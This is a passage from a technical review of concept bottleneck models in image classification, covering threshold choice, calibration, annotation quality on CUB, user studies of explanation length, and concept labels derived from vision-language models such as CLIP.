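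With the original training data and a threshold of 0.5, standard logistic regression correctly classified 31% of the malignant tumours and 96% of the benign ones. When the threshold was lowered to the prevalence of malignancy (0.192), or the training data were rebalanced and the threshold kept at 0.5, the models correctly classified 69–75% of the malignant tumours and 74–78% of the benign ones. Balanced accuracy rose from about 64% to about 74%, while the share of all tumours classified correctly fell from about 82% to about 75%.

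Rebalancing mostly added a constant to the logits, which the study estimated at between 1.3 and 1.5, and did not help the models rank patients. For an imbalance of 4.2 to 1, the formula for class weights predicts a constant of log w = 1.44, so it describes real models well, at least simple ones.

One can undo the weighting by moving the threshold. To label a concept "active" when its true chance is at least t, the threshold on the weighted score should be

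wt / (wt + 1 − t)

With w = 9, the threshold that gives the fewest wrong labels is 0.9. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves a more general result for F1 and related measures. Any score that ranks images in the same order as the true probability can reach the best possible value with the right threshold. A model with distorted scores can therefore still produce good lists, but its users have to know the weight or refit the threshold.

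### One threshold for all concepts or one for each

A single threshold works if every neuron is calibrated and the relative harm of false "active" and false "inactive" labels is the same for every concept. But some neurons may be overconfident and others underconfident, so a shared threshold would label some concepts "active" too often and others too rarely. Fitting a threshold for each concept on validation images can correct this. In *ActivationReasoning*, Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) fit a separate threshold for each concept in a language model, choosing the one that maximises balanced accuracy on labelled examples.

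*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes another common rule, which counts a neuron as active on a fixed fraction of images, such as the 5% where its value is highest. This rule needs no calibration, but its accuracy depends heavily on the fraction chosen. If a concept is present in 20% of images, a neuron that is active on only 5% misses at least three quarters of the images that contain the concept.

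Fitted thresholds suffer from sampling error, which depends mainly on the number of positive examples. Suppose someone sets the threshold so that 80% of a concept's positive validation images pass. The share of new positive images that pass then has a standard error of about 5 percentage points if there were 60 positive validation images, and about 13 points if there were 10.

Searching for the best threshold also overstates the neuron's accuracy, because the search fits chance patterns in the validation set. A neuron that gives random scores has a true balanced accuracy of 0.50 at any threshold. With ten positives and many negatives in the validation set, its measured balanced accuracy at the best threshold is about 0.59 on average. With 60 positives, it is still 0.54.

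*QureRadEmbed* (2026) set its thresholds for 131 X-ray tags and 256 CT tags on the same labels it used for testing, and it describes the resulting figures as optimistic. The thresholds maximise sensitivity plus specificity, which is the same as maximising balanced accuracy. Forty of the tags have fewer than 25 positive examples.

Wang, Zhang and Mehta (2026) tested a remedy in their competition entry, *DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmedical 2026*, which combined three networks to detect 1,000 concepts in radiology images. They tuned a threshold for each concept on 9,620 validation images. For the 910 concepts with fewer than 50 positives in that set, they replaced the tuned threshold with a global one of 0.490. For the other 90, they averaged the two, with a weight of 0.7 on the tuned threshold. The entry won the concept detection task with an F1 of 0.5790 on the test set. The same networks scored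 0.5763 with unmodified tuned thresholds.

The gain is small, but the competition averaged F1 over images, so rare concepts had little effect on the score. Half of all concept occurrences in the training data come from just 32 concepts, and the thresholds for rare concepts could be quite wrong without lowering the score much. Even with more than 9,000 validation images, Wang and colleagues had enough positives to trust a tuned threshold for only 90 of 1,000 concepts.

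Recalibrating each neuron and then using one cost-based threshold avoids part of this problem. With Platt scaling, a threshold of t on the recalibrated probability σ(aℓ + b) becomes a separate threshold on each neuron's logit:

ℓ ≥ (log(t / (1 − t)) − b) / a

For the earlier "grey leg" neuron, with a = 0.6 and b = −0.9, a calibrated probability of 0.5 corresponds to a raw logit of 1.5, or a raw score of 0.82. A calibrated probability of 1/6 corresponds to a raw score of 0.23. All the validation images help determine a and b, whereas a direct search for a threshold depends heavily on the few images near it. The weights given to false positives and false negatives can also change later without refitting a and b.

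### Concepts that exclude each other

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that CUB has a separate yes-or-no concept for each wing colour, such as red or brown, rather than a single "wing colour" concept. Applying a threshold to each one separately can mark two colours as active, or none.

Suppose a bird's wing has exactly one colour and, given the photograph, the probabilities are 0.40 for black, 0.35 for brown and 0.25 for grey. At a threshold of 0.5, no colour is active, although one must be present. At 0.3, black and brown are both active, and at 0.2, all three are. Class weights make this worse. With w = 9, the scores become 0.86, 0.83 and 0.75, so all three colours are active even at a threshold of 0.5.

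One fix is to activate only the most likely colour. The resulting list is the most likely to be entirely right, but it doesn't have the fewest wrong labels on average. Leaving every colour inactive makes exactly one label wrong, while activating black makes two labels wrong (black and the true colour) 60% of the time, an average of 1.2. The threshold with the fewest errors produces a list with no colour, which can't be true of any bird. Activating the most likely colour is better for a user who reads the labels together as a description, even though that colour is wrong more often than right.

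The repair would be wrong for birds whose wings have more than one colour. It can also conflict with the class-level annotations. If annotators split 40%, 35% and 25% over three colours, none has a majority, so the species is labelled as having no wing colour. The same happens if its colour is among the rare concepts that Koh and colleagues dropped. A model can then learn to predict no wing colour for such species, which is correct according to its annotations.

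### Lists of the top k concepts

Many papers avoid thresholds by showing the k concepts that contribute most to the predicted class. A concept's contribution is its activation (its score or logit) times its weight for that class. The list is easy to read because its length is fixed, but it doesn't show which concepts are active, since a concept with a low score and a large weight can rank above one that is almost certainly present.

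A top-k list can contain absent concepts. If a concept's activation and weight are both negative, their product is positive, so "yellow belly" can appear among the top concepts because the bird doesn't have one. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) notes that this can happen in models with negative weights. It used a smaller k on a set of animal photographs because some models often had fewer than five concepts with both a positive score and a positive contribution.

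*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for concept explanations, shows the top five contributions, rescaled to add up to 1, and drops any below 0.01. Contributions of 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and so do contributions ten times smaller. So the reader can't tell whether the model found strong evidence for these concepts or hardly any.

Karadag and colleagues studied which explanations people prefer by comparing three bottlenecks, LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite, on 100 images each of birds, everyday objects and scenes. Participants, most of them students, saw an image, its true class, and the predictions and concept lists of two models. They chose the more useful list or called the two equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of 900 comparisons. All three agreed in only 31.4%, counting both kinds of tie as one answer, and they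 gave three different answers in 12.1%. At least two preferred the same model in 68.8%.

Karadag and colleagues then looked for an automatic judge that agrees with people. The best was a group of five open-weight models that can read images, each of which scores an explanation from 1 to 9. The sum of their scores recovered 70.7% of clear human preferences, compared with 50% by chance, and 83.3% where people were unanimous. On birds, agreement was only 66.7% even in the unanimous cases. The group then scored five bottlenecks, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for CUB:

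| Model | Explanation score | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.71 | 76.9% |
| VLG-CBM | 0.59 | 75.8% |
| CBM-Suite | 0.49 | 86.7% |
| LF-CBM | 0.49 | 74.3% |
| V2C-CBM | 0.31 | 83.0% |

The two most accurate models came third and last, so accuracy is a poor guide to how convincing a list looks. The scores only rank lists against each other, so a high score doesn't establish that a list is right. Karadag and colleagues caution that a preferred explanation may be incomplete or unfaithful. People and judges also saw only rescaled contributions, so neither could penalise a model for showing five concepts with very weak evidence.

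### How many concepts people can use

The best evidence on list length comes from *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022). They recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and gave them either example images or a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants given concepts marked the ones they could see in a photograph. Their answers determined a score for each of four classes, and the highest-scoring class counted as their prediction of the model's output.

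| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Model's class predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and recognised a smaller share of the concepts, but predicted the model's class about equally well. Individual results for recognition and prediction varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points. When asked which length they preferred, 28% of people chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64.

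Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts, a limit that reflects people's stated preferences more than any sudden drop in performance at 32. Recognition fell by about 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts and by only 4 between 16 and 32, which favors lists closer to 8.

If 20% of the 112 labels in a full CUB list are active, that is about 22 concepts, more than most participants wanted. If all 112 neurons had the same spread of scores as the invented one above, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would lengthen the list of active concepts from about 22 to about 30. By contrast, a flat threshold of 0.40 on the radiology concepts of Wang and colleagues left an average of only 2.05 concepts per image.

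Another way to get a short list is to build a model with few concepts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, cite Ramaswamy and colleagues as a reason for using only six. Their interface shows all six, in blue if the model detected the concept and in grey if it didn't. In their study of 363 people sorting fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, seeing the concepts made little difference overall. People were right 83% of the time with the concepts and 81% with the model's verdict alone. On emails the model got wrong, however, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the verdict.

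## How many of the concept labels for a single image are right?

Papers report concept accuracy as an average over many images, but a user reads the list for one. With 112 concepts and an accuracy of 95%, the average CUB photograph gets

112 × 0.05 = 5.6

wrong labels. Even the joint model of Koh and colleagues, with a concept error of 0.031, gets about 3.5 labels wrong per photograph, and nothing in the list marks which ones.

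If each of the 112 labels had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all of them would be right for only about 0.3% of images (0.95¹¹²). At the same average error rate, this share would be even lower if some concepts were harder than others, because a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. But real errors are not independent, so the true share can be far higher.

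### Wrong labels come in clusters

A model could get every label right in 75% of photographs and average 22.4 wrong labels in the rest. It would also average 5.6 wrong labels across all photographs, so its concept accuracy would be 95%, but three out of four lists would be perfect. The average alone can't distinguish this model from one that makes five or six mistakes in every photograph.

Label errors cluster, partly because CUB has a separate concept for each back pattern, so a model that mistakes a solid back for a striped one usually gets two labels wrong. Concepts for different body parts are also related. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024) note in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* that "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" are highly correlated. In earlier bottlenecks, correcting one of these labels does not correct the other. The energy-based model scores combinations of concepts and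 species together, so correcting the breast label can also change the belly label.

Class-level annotations give every photograph of a species the same 112 concept labels, so a model that mistakes one species for another is likely to mislabel every concept on which the two differ. Saralajew and colleagues show this by thresholding a CEM's scores for each test photograph and finding the species whose annotations best matched the resulting labels. The closest species differed from the model's output in 3.93 labels on average, and it was the correct species for 70.5% of the photographs.

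The CEM's concept accuracy of 94.9% means that its lists differ from the correct species in about 5.7 labels on average, 1.8 more than from the closest species. This gap comes entirely from the 29.5% of photographs where another species is closer, so in those photographs the correct species is on average about six labels further away than the closest one. Independent errors would almost never produce such a large gap, because it takes at least six mistakes on exactly the concepts where the two species differ. A list with errors may therefore be a fairly coherent description of the wrong bird, which is harder for a user to notice than a few odd labels.

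### Why accuracy flatters

If 20% of concepts are active on average, a model that labels every concept "inactive" is right 80% of the time without using the image. A model with 95% accuracy makes a quarter as many errors, which is good but less impressive than the accuracy alone suggests.

Koh and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.92 for their bottlenecks, which fits with about 20% of concepts being present in a photograph. With 3.5 wrong labels per photograph, an F1 of 0.92 implies about 20 correct "active" labels. Adding the present concepts that the model misses gives about 22 out of 112.

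Two measures describe how well a model handles these 22. Precision is the share of "active" labels that are right, and recall is the share of present concepts that the model labels "active". Both depend on how the 5.6 errors divide into false alarms and misses:

| Errors per photograph | Labelled "active" | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 false alarms | 28.0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 false alarms, 2.8 misses | 22.4 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
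| 5.6 misses | 16.8 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

All three models have the same concept accuracy. When a model's errors are split evenly between the two labels, one in eight "active" labels is wrong, compared with one in 32 "inactive" labels. Class weights in training raise the scores, which moves a model towards the top row, where one in five "active" labels is wrong.

### Judging the active labels

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, argue that research on concept bottlenecks should judge models by the precision of their active concepts, because concept accuracy can be deceptively high when most concepts are absent. They tested models on CUB with the image-level annotations of all 312 attributes, not the usual 112 class-level ones. A typical photograph has only about 31 of the 312 attributes (10%), so marking every attribute absent would be right for about 90% of them.

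One of Panousis and Marcos's models is an ordinary bottleneck. A single linear layer, trained on the annotations, predicts the attributes from CLIP's image features, and a second layer predicts the species. They applied different thresholds to the concept scores and retrained the species layer for each threshold. The table shows their results converted to approximate numbers of labels per photograph.

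| Threshold | Labelled "active" | Of these, right | Precision | Recall | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75 | 27 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 79.3% |
| 0.3 | 36 | 19 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 72.4% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 61.7% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 8 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 46.9% |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 15.4% |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the list has about 20 active concepts, of which seven are wrong, and it omits 18 of the 31 concepts present. Comparing the rows shows that labels with scores between 0.5 and 0.7 are right about 54% of the time, those between 0.7 and 0.9 about 73%, and those above 0.9 about 88%. This model's scores are roughly calibrated against the image-level annotations. About two thirds of its wrong "active" labels have scores below 0.7, so showing the scores would help a user spot the wrong labels.

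The other models add a gate for each concept, which controls whether the concept can contribute to the prediction for a given image. The gates are trained on the species labels, with a penalty for letting many concepts through, but not on whether the concepts are right. A concept is active if its gate value is above a threshold. The next table compares two models with the same kind of gate, one using concept scores from the trained linear layer and the other using scores directly from CLIP.

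| Source of concept scores | Labelled "active" | Of these, right | Precision | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on annotations | 10.6 | 5.7 | 0.54 | 90.2% | 77.5% |
| CLIP | 13.7 | 2.5 | 0.18 | 87.1% | 76.4% |

The two models differ by only three points in concept accuracy and one point in species accuracy, but one has three times the precision of the other. Neither has clearly higher concept accuracy than a list that marks every concept inactive. On SUN, a set of scene photographs with 102 attributes, the model trained on annotations had a precision of 0.35 and the CLIP model had 0.13, although the CLIP model recognised more of the scenes (62.0% against 56.4%).

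For one photograph of a Cactus Wren, the annotator recorded 34 of the 312 attributes. The gated model trained on annotations picked 12 concepts, of which 6 were right. The CLIP-based model with the highest species accuracy picked 27, of which 2 were right. Picking 27 attributes at random would give about 3 right.

Panousis and Marcos combine precision P with species accuracy A and sparsity S, the share of concepts that are inactive, into a measure they call Clarity:

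Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

The score is a harmonic mean of three values, so a low value for any of them pulls it down. The model trained on annotations scores 0.72 and the CLIP model scores 0.38, and the difference is almost entirely due to precision.

They also asked 50 people to look at the active concepts for 30 images each and rate, from −2 to 2, whether the model had classified the image correctly. The average rating was 0.79 for models trained on annotations and −0.03 for CLIP-based models. Across models, the average rating correlated strongly with Clarity (0.97) and with precision alone (0.94), but not with species accuracy (−0.47). The reported significance levels imply that these correlations come from only eight models, too few to establish that Clarity predicts the ratings better than precision does. The averages measure how much people believed the model, not how often their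 judgements were right.

Panousis and Marcos deliberately leave recall out of Clarity, because they want to allow short descriptions that are informative without being complete. That makes sense for a list that shows only active concepts. But if the list also labels the remaining concepts "inactive", every missed concept becomes a false statement about the bird, so a user who reads both kinds of label needs recall as well as precision. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, the ordinary bottleneck has a precision of 0.88 but wrongly labels about 29 of the 31 present concepts "inactive".

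### What counts as right on CUB

The precision of 0.88 from the earlier arithmetic is hard to compare with the 0.65 measured by Panousis and Marcos, partly because the two figures use different annotations. Saralajew and colleagues trained and tested the same types of model on both kinds of annotation, using the usual 112 concepts. Besides accuracy, they report the AUC, the chance that a photograph with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Labelling everything "inactive" can't raise the AUC above the 50% expected from guessing. All values are percentages.

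| Model | Accuracy, class-level | AUC, class-level | Accuracy, image-level | AUC, image-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 94.8 | 89.4 | 80.2 | 64.0 |
| CEM | 94.9 | 90.2 | 79.8 | 66.6 |
| Small-patch model | 90.4 | 83.2 | 74.8 | 70.2 |

With class-level annotations, the joint model gets about 6 labels wrong per photograph. With image-level annotations, it gets about 22 wrong, and its AUC is closer to that of random guessing than to a perfect score. The small-patch model has the lowest accuracy on image-level annotations but the highest AUC, so the two metrics can rank models in opposite orders.

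The two kinds of annotation disagree on 18% of image–concept pairs, or about 20 labels per photograph. In about 13 of these, the annotator recorded a concept that the class-level annotation marks as absent, and in about 7 the reverse is true. If the class-level annotations mark 22 concepts as present, the annotator recorded about 28, and only 15 are on both lists. A model that reproduced the class-level annotations perfectly would have a concept accuracy of 100%, but its precision and recall against the annotator's record would be 0.68 and 0.54. The image-level accuracies in the table also look less impressive with 28 concepts present, since labelling every concept "inactive" would score 75%.

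Saralajew and colleagues identify three causes of disagreement. First, the bird's pose, an obstacle or low resolution can hide concepts that are typical of the species. This affects tail concepts and details of shape more than overall colour. Second, the majority vote removes real differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Third, annotators make mistakes. One recorded concepts for the body and tail from a photograph that shows only the bird's head.

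Koh and colleagues knew about the exceptions for hidden parts, sex and age, and considered class-level annotations mostly accurate for CUB. When they simulated a human correcting the model's concepts, they treated every concept that was not visible as absent, even if the class-level annotation marked it as present. They did not apply this rule in training or when measuring concept accuracy. If a branch hides a bird's grey legs, marking "grey leg" as active therefore counts as right when they measure concept accuracy but wrong when they simulate corrections.

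A model that always recognises the species and copies its class-level annotations scores 100% on concept accuracy, and a model that sometimes gets the species wrong could still do well this way. Koh and colleagues' standard network got the species wrong in 17.5% of photographs. By copying the annotations of the species it predicted, it would match the joint model's concept error of 0.031 if the wrong species differed from the correct one in about 20 of 112 concepts on average. Species that a network confuses tend to look alike, so they may well differ in fewer. High concept accuracy on class-level annotations is therefore no evidence that a model has learned to recognise the individual concepts.

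### Annotators' mistakes

Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can score well above 82% on class-level annotations only by predicting typical concepts that are not visible in the image. This would follow if the image-level annotations were correct, but the workers made mistakes too, which is why Koh and colleagues introduced the vote.

Suppose all the birds of a species visibly have a black wing and each annotator has a 70% chance of recording it. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, and a majority vote among 59 annotators would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. The class-level annotation would be correct for every photograph but match only 70% of the individual records. An agreement of 82% is therefore not enough to tell which kind of annotation is wrong when they differ.

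Agreement rises only to 84% among the most certain annotations, which make up about 55% of the total. Saralajew and colleagues conclude from this that the mismatch is structural and does not come from uncertain annotations. That is plausible for hidden parts and for differences between the sexes, but people can also be certain and wrong. Someone who doesn't know the word "rufous" may be sure that a reddish-brown belly is red.

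Testing each model on the kind of annotation it was not trained on gives some evidence of noise. These are the concept accuracies of the joint model in the same study, averaged over three data splits:

| Trained on | Tested on class-level | Tested on image-level |
|---|---|---|
| Class-level annotations | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| Image-level annotations | 84.1% | 80.0% |

The model trained on image-level annotations agrees better with the class-level annotations, which it wasn't trained on, than with new image-level annotations. One likely reason is that annotators' individual mistakes are unpredictable, and the vote that produces the class-level annotations removes many of them. The model trained on class-level annotations also predicts image-level annotations slightly better than the model trained on image-level annotations does. However, both results would also occur if the models mainly recognised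 the species and predicted its typical concepts, so they don't establish that either model reads the concepts off the image.

Noise in the annotations also makes models worse at recognising species. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) added noise to the training labels and measured a 16.6% drop in accuracy on CUB with 10% noise and a 51% drop with 30%. Corrupting only the concept annotations lowered accuracy almost as much as corrupting both the concept annotations and the species labels. In experiments by Saralajew and colleagues, the joint model reached 72.6% species accuracy when trained on class-level annotations and 58.2% when trained on image-level ones. Some of that gap may be due to noise, and some may be because class-level annotations reveal the species.

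*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also uses the majority vote, but warns that voting can make models less fair. A vote within a species always favours the larger group. If 60% of a species' photographs show black males and 40% show brown females, the class-level annotation is "black" for all of them, and a model that correctly labels a female "brown" is marked wrong on two labels, "black" and "brown".

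## What changes when the concept labels used in training come from a vision-language model?

Most image collections have no concept annotations, and making them is expensive. For CUB, workers gave about 3.7 million yes-or-no answers. Many recent concept bottlenecks therefore get their concept values from a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text. The number behind a label is then often not a probability, so a threshold of 0.5 loses its meaning. The mistakes also come from a single model, which tends to repeat them from image to image, whereas with many annotators a majority vote can remove individual slips.

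### Where the concept values come from

A post-hoc bottleneck starts from a trained image network and leaves it unchanged. For each concept, someone collects images with and without it, often from a separate annotated dataset such as Broden. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups using the network's activations, and its weights form a concept vector w. For a new image with activations a, the concept value is the product w·a, which can be any real number. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design as having no constant term in this value. If the classifier was trained with a constant term b, its boundary is at w·a = −b, so a concept value above zero doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier would have labelled the concept as present.

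LaBo, short for "language in a bottle", needs no example images of each concept. CLIP turns the photograph into a vector u and the text "grey leg" into a vector v, and the concept value is their cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which lies between −1 and 1. A linear layer maps these similarities to classes. A softmax makes all the layer's weights positive, so a low similarity for "yellow belly" can never count in favour of a species.

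LF-CBM, the "label-free" bottleneck, uses CLIP's similarities as training targets for a linear layer on top of another image network. The "grey leg" neuron and CLIP each produce a list of values over the training images, and training makes the two lists as similar as possible, again measured by the cosine. Doubling all the neuron's values doesn't change this cosine. The usual version also standardises both lists first, so adding a constant to every value doesn't change it either. The neuron therefore learns which images should score higher than others, but its training sets no threshold between "absent" and "present".

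VLG-CBM labels its training images with Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for whatever a text describes. The detector returns boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and a concept counts as present if at least one box scores above a threshold. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole et al.) sets this threshold at 0.15. The concept neurons then learn to predict these yes-or-no labels with a cross-entropy loss, so their sigmoid scores are probabilities that the detector finds a box above the threshold, rather than that the concept is present. With a threshold of 0.3, fewer training images would count as positive, and the same photograph would get a lower score.

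A more direct method asks a chat model that can read images whether the concept is present, and uses its probability of answering "yes".

| Method | Concept value | Is it a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Product with a concept vector | No |
| LaBo | CLIP similarity | No |
| LF-CBM | Output that imitates CLIP similarities | No |
| VLG-CBM | Sigmoid score learned from detections | Yes, of a detection above the cut |
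| Chat model | Chance of the answer "yes" | Yes, of the word "yes" |

A language model often supplies the concept names as well. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) list some that passed the original filters for CUB, including "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". A photograph can't show a voice, so marking that concept active or inactive gives the reader no information about the image.

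### Why 0 and 0.5 have no fixed meaning for a similarity

Suppose CLIP gives a photograph a similarity of 0.25 with "grey leg" and 0.21 with "yellow belly" (invented numbers). Both concepts are active at a threshold of 0 and inactive at 0.5. Applying a sigmoid doesn't help, because it maps the range from −1 to 1 onto 0.27 to 0.73 and puts every positive similarity above 0.5. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 when it compares captions, but the sigmoid of 25 or 21 is practically 1, which may be why LaBo's scores all seemed to be near 1 in the calibration tests.

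In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) compared the concept activations of four vision-language models, CLIP, SigLIP, SAIL and FLAIR, on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They used 4,751 concepts that GPT-3 had written for these classes and, as a control, random strings such as "gsankm". For each photograph they kept the 100 highest activations. The four distributions differed substantially in scale and spread. SAIL's values were the most spread out, while those from CLIP and SigLIP were much closer together. SAIL also gave high values to random strings as well as to real concepts. A threshold that suits SAIL could therefore put almost all of CLIP's values on the same side. Tapli and colleagues conclude that no single threshold works for all vision-language models.

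They also measured how far each model singles out a few concepts per image. They standardised the activations, turned the top 100 into shares with a softmax and computed the entropy of the shares. The exponential of the entropy is easier to read: it is 100 if all 100 concepts have equal shares, and lower if a few dominate. For CUB, the published entropies convert to these values:

| Concept set | CLIP | SigLIP | FLAIR | SAIL |
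|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird attributes | 86 | 87 | 86 | 74 |
| Terms from Roman law | 83 | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| Random strings | 94 | 89 | 97 | 95 |

Tapli and colleagues expect relevant concepts to have the lowest values, and they do with three of the models. But with CLIP, which most of these bottlenecks use, terms from Roman law stood out slightly more on bird photographs than the birds' own attributes did.

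### Ways to get a usable threshold

The simplest remedy is to standardise the similarities, as Tapli and colleagues do:

z = (s − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the training data. This puts different models on one scale, but z = 0 now means "average", not "absent". If someone standardises each concept separately and its values are spread evenly around the mean, half of all photographs end up above zero. On CUB, about 56 of the 112 concepts would be active in a typical photograph, although only about 22 are present, so at least 34 active labels would be wrong. If the values follow a normal distribution, a cut at z = 0.84 marks the right number of images for a concept with a prevalence of 20%, and a cut at 1.28 does so for 10%. Someone has to know the prevalence, though, and estimating it takes human annotations.

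Another option is to compare the photograph with two texts, such as "a bird with grey legs" and "a bird without grey legs". If their similarities are s₁ and s₀, a softmax over the two gives

σ((s₁ − s₀) / T)

where σ is now the sigmoid and T is a temperature. Equal similarities give exactly 0.5, so the threshold has a natural place. With similarities of 0.26 and 0.25 and T = 0.01, the score is 0.73, and with T = 0.1 it is 0.52. The label doesn't depend on T, but the score does. The label is only as good as CLIP's grasp of the word "without", because the two texts are otherwise the same and a small effect of the wording can outweigh the leg.

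Other models learn to predict whether a concept is present. The Coarse-to-Fine CBM predicts an on-or-off indicator for each concept from the image, and the class predictor uses a concept's similarity score only if its indicator is on. A threshold on the indicator's probability has a clear meaning inside the model because it determines whether the concept is used in the prediction. But the indicator is trained on class labels, like the gates that Panousis and Marcos tested, so it picks out concepts that help with classification, whether or not the image shows them.

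A fourth option is to fit a logistic regression for each concept on images with human annotations, as Debole and colleagues (2025) did to turn CLIP's output into yes-or-no labels. This gives a probability, so 0.5 is a meaningful cutoff, but it requires the annotations that these models were meant to avoid.

### How often the labels are right

That 2025 paper measured how well labels from three vision-language models, CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA (a chat model that can read images), agree with human annotations. Each cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over concepts.

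| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Oddly, the models do best on fine details of birds and worst on the colours and shapes of simple 3D objects. Debole and colleagues suggest that the rendered scenes look too unlike the photographs the models were trained on. The class labels given to the models may also have helped more with the birds. The LLaVA prompt includes the image's class before the question about the concept, and *Concepts Worth Having* describes giving Grounding DINO the image together with its label. On CUB the label is the species, which completely determines the class-level annotations. On CelebA it is only the person's gender, and on Shapes3d only whether the picture contains a red pill.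 Some of the agreement on CUB may therefore come from what the models learned about a species' typical appearance.

In the journal version, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) conclude that concept labels from vision-language models can differ noticeably from expert annotations, depending on the task. *Concepts Worth Having* compares trained bottlenecks that all use the same 112 concepts on CUB. The hybrid among them is the Gaussian process model from the calibration tests, which needs human annotations for only 340 images.

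| Model | Images with human annotations | Concept F1 | Concept AUC | Species F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 100% | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 7% | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| LaBo | none | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| LF-CBM | none | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| VLG-CBM | none | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Hybrid on CLIP features | 7% | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Hybrid on DINOv3 features | 7% | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

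The concept F1 is a "macro" score, the mean of one F1 for the label "active" and one for "inactive". With 20% of concepts present, a model that ignores the image and labels everything "inactive" scores 0.44. LF-CBM's 0.48 is hardly better than that, and LaBo's 0.56 is not much better. Debole and colleagues don't state the threshold they applied to the similarities. A badly chosen threshold could explain a low F1, but not a low AUC, which depends only on how a concept's scores rank the photographs. LF-CBM's AUC of 0.45 is below the 0.50 expected from guessing, so no choice of threshold would make its lists reliable.

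LF-CBM still recognised species almost as well as the fully supervised bottleneck. It builds on an image network already trained to distinguish the 200 species, and its concept neurons transmit the information needed to do so regardless of their names. On CelebA, LF-CBM predicted gender better than the fully supervised model (F1 of 0.99 against 0.96), although it was much worse at predicting concepts (0.58 against 0.77).

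VLG-CBM is the exception on CUB, but it did worse on other datasets. Its concept AUC was 0.68 on Shapes3d, 0.62 on CelebA and 0.50 on the skin lesions of Derma, which is no better than chance. On the two datasets besides CUB that both papers cover, these results match the quality of the detector's labels.

LaBo and the CLIP version of the hybrid both start from CLIP's image vectors, but LaBo has an AUC of 0.66 and the hybrid 0.92. The vectors therefore contain much more information about the birds' attributes than comparing them with the attribute's name reveals, and a few hundred annotated images are enough to extract it. The method for choosing what to annotate mattered little. Debole and colleagues got a concept F1 of 0.82 with CLIP features when they annotated the concepts for which the Gaussian process's predictions were least certain, and 0.81 when they annotated random images.

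The 7% figure may make the task look easier than it would be elsewhere. If the annotations are class-level, as is usual with these 112 concepts, one annotated photograph gives all the concept labels for its species. A random draw of 340 photographs would include about 82% of the 200 species. The hybrid could then do well by recognising similar birds and copying their labels, which would not work for concepts that vary within a class.

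These neurons can also be informative about several concepts at once. Debole and colleagues tested this by training a random forest to predict the human annotations from all the concept values. Their disentanglement score is 1 if every neuron is informative about only one concept and 0 if each is equally informative about all of them. On CUB it was 0.75 with full supervision, 0.61 for VLG-CBM and 0.19 for both LaBo and LF-CBM. A high "grey leg" value in LaBo or LF-CBM is thus about as likely to reflect some other feature of the bird as its leg colour.

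### Random concepts can classify well too

Tapli and colleagues trained linear bottlenecks with random strings or terms from Roman law as concepts and still got more than 85% accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes. The reason is simple algebra. If one matrix W_c turns the activations a into concept values and another, W_f, turns those into class totals, then

W_f (W_c a) = (W_f W_c) a

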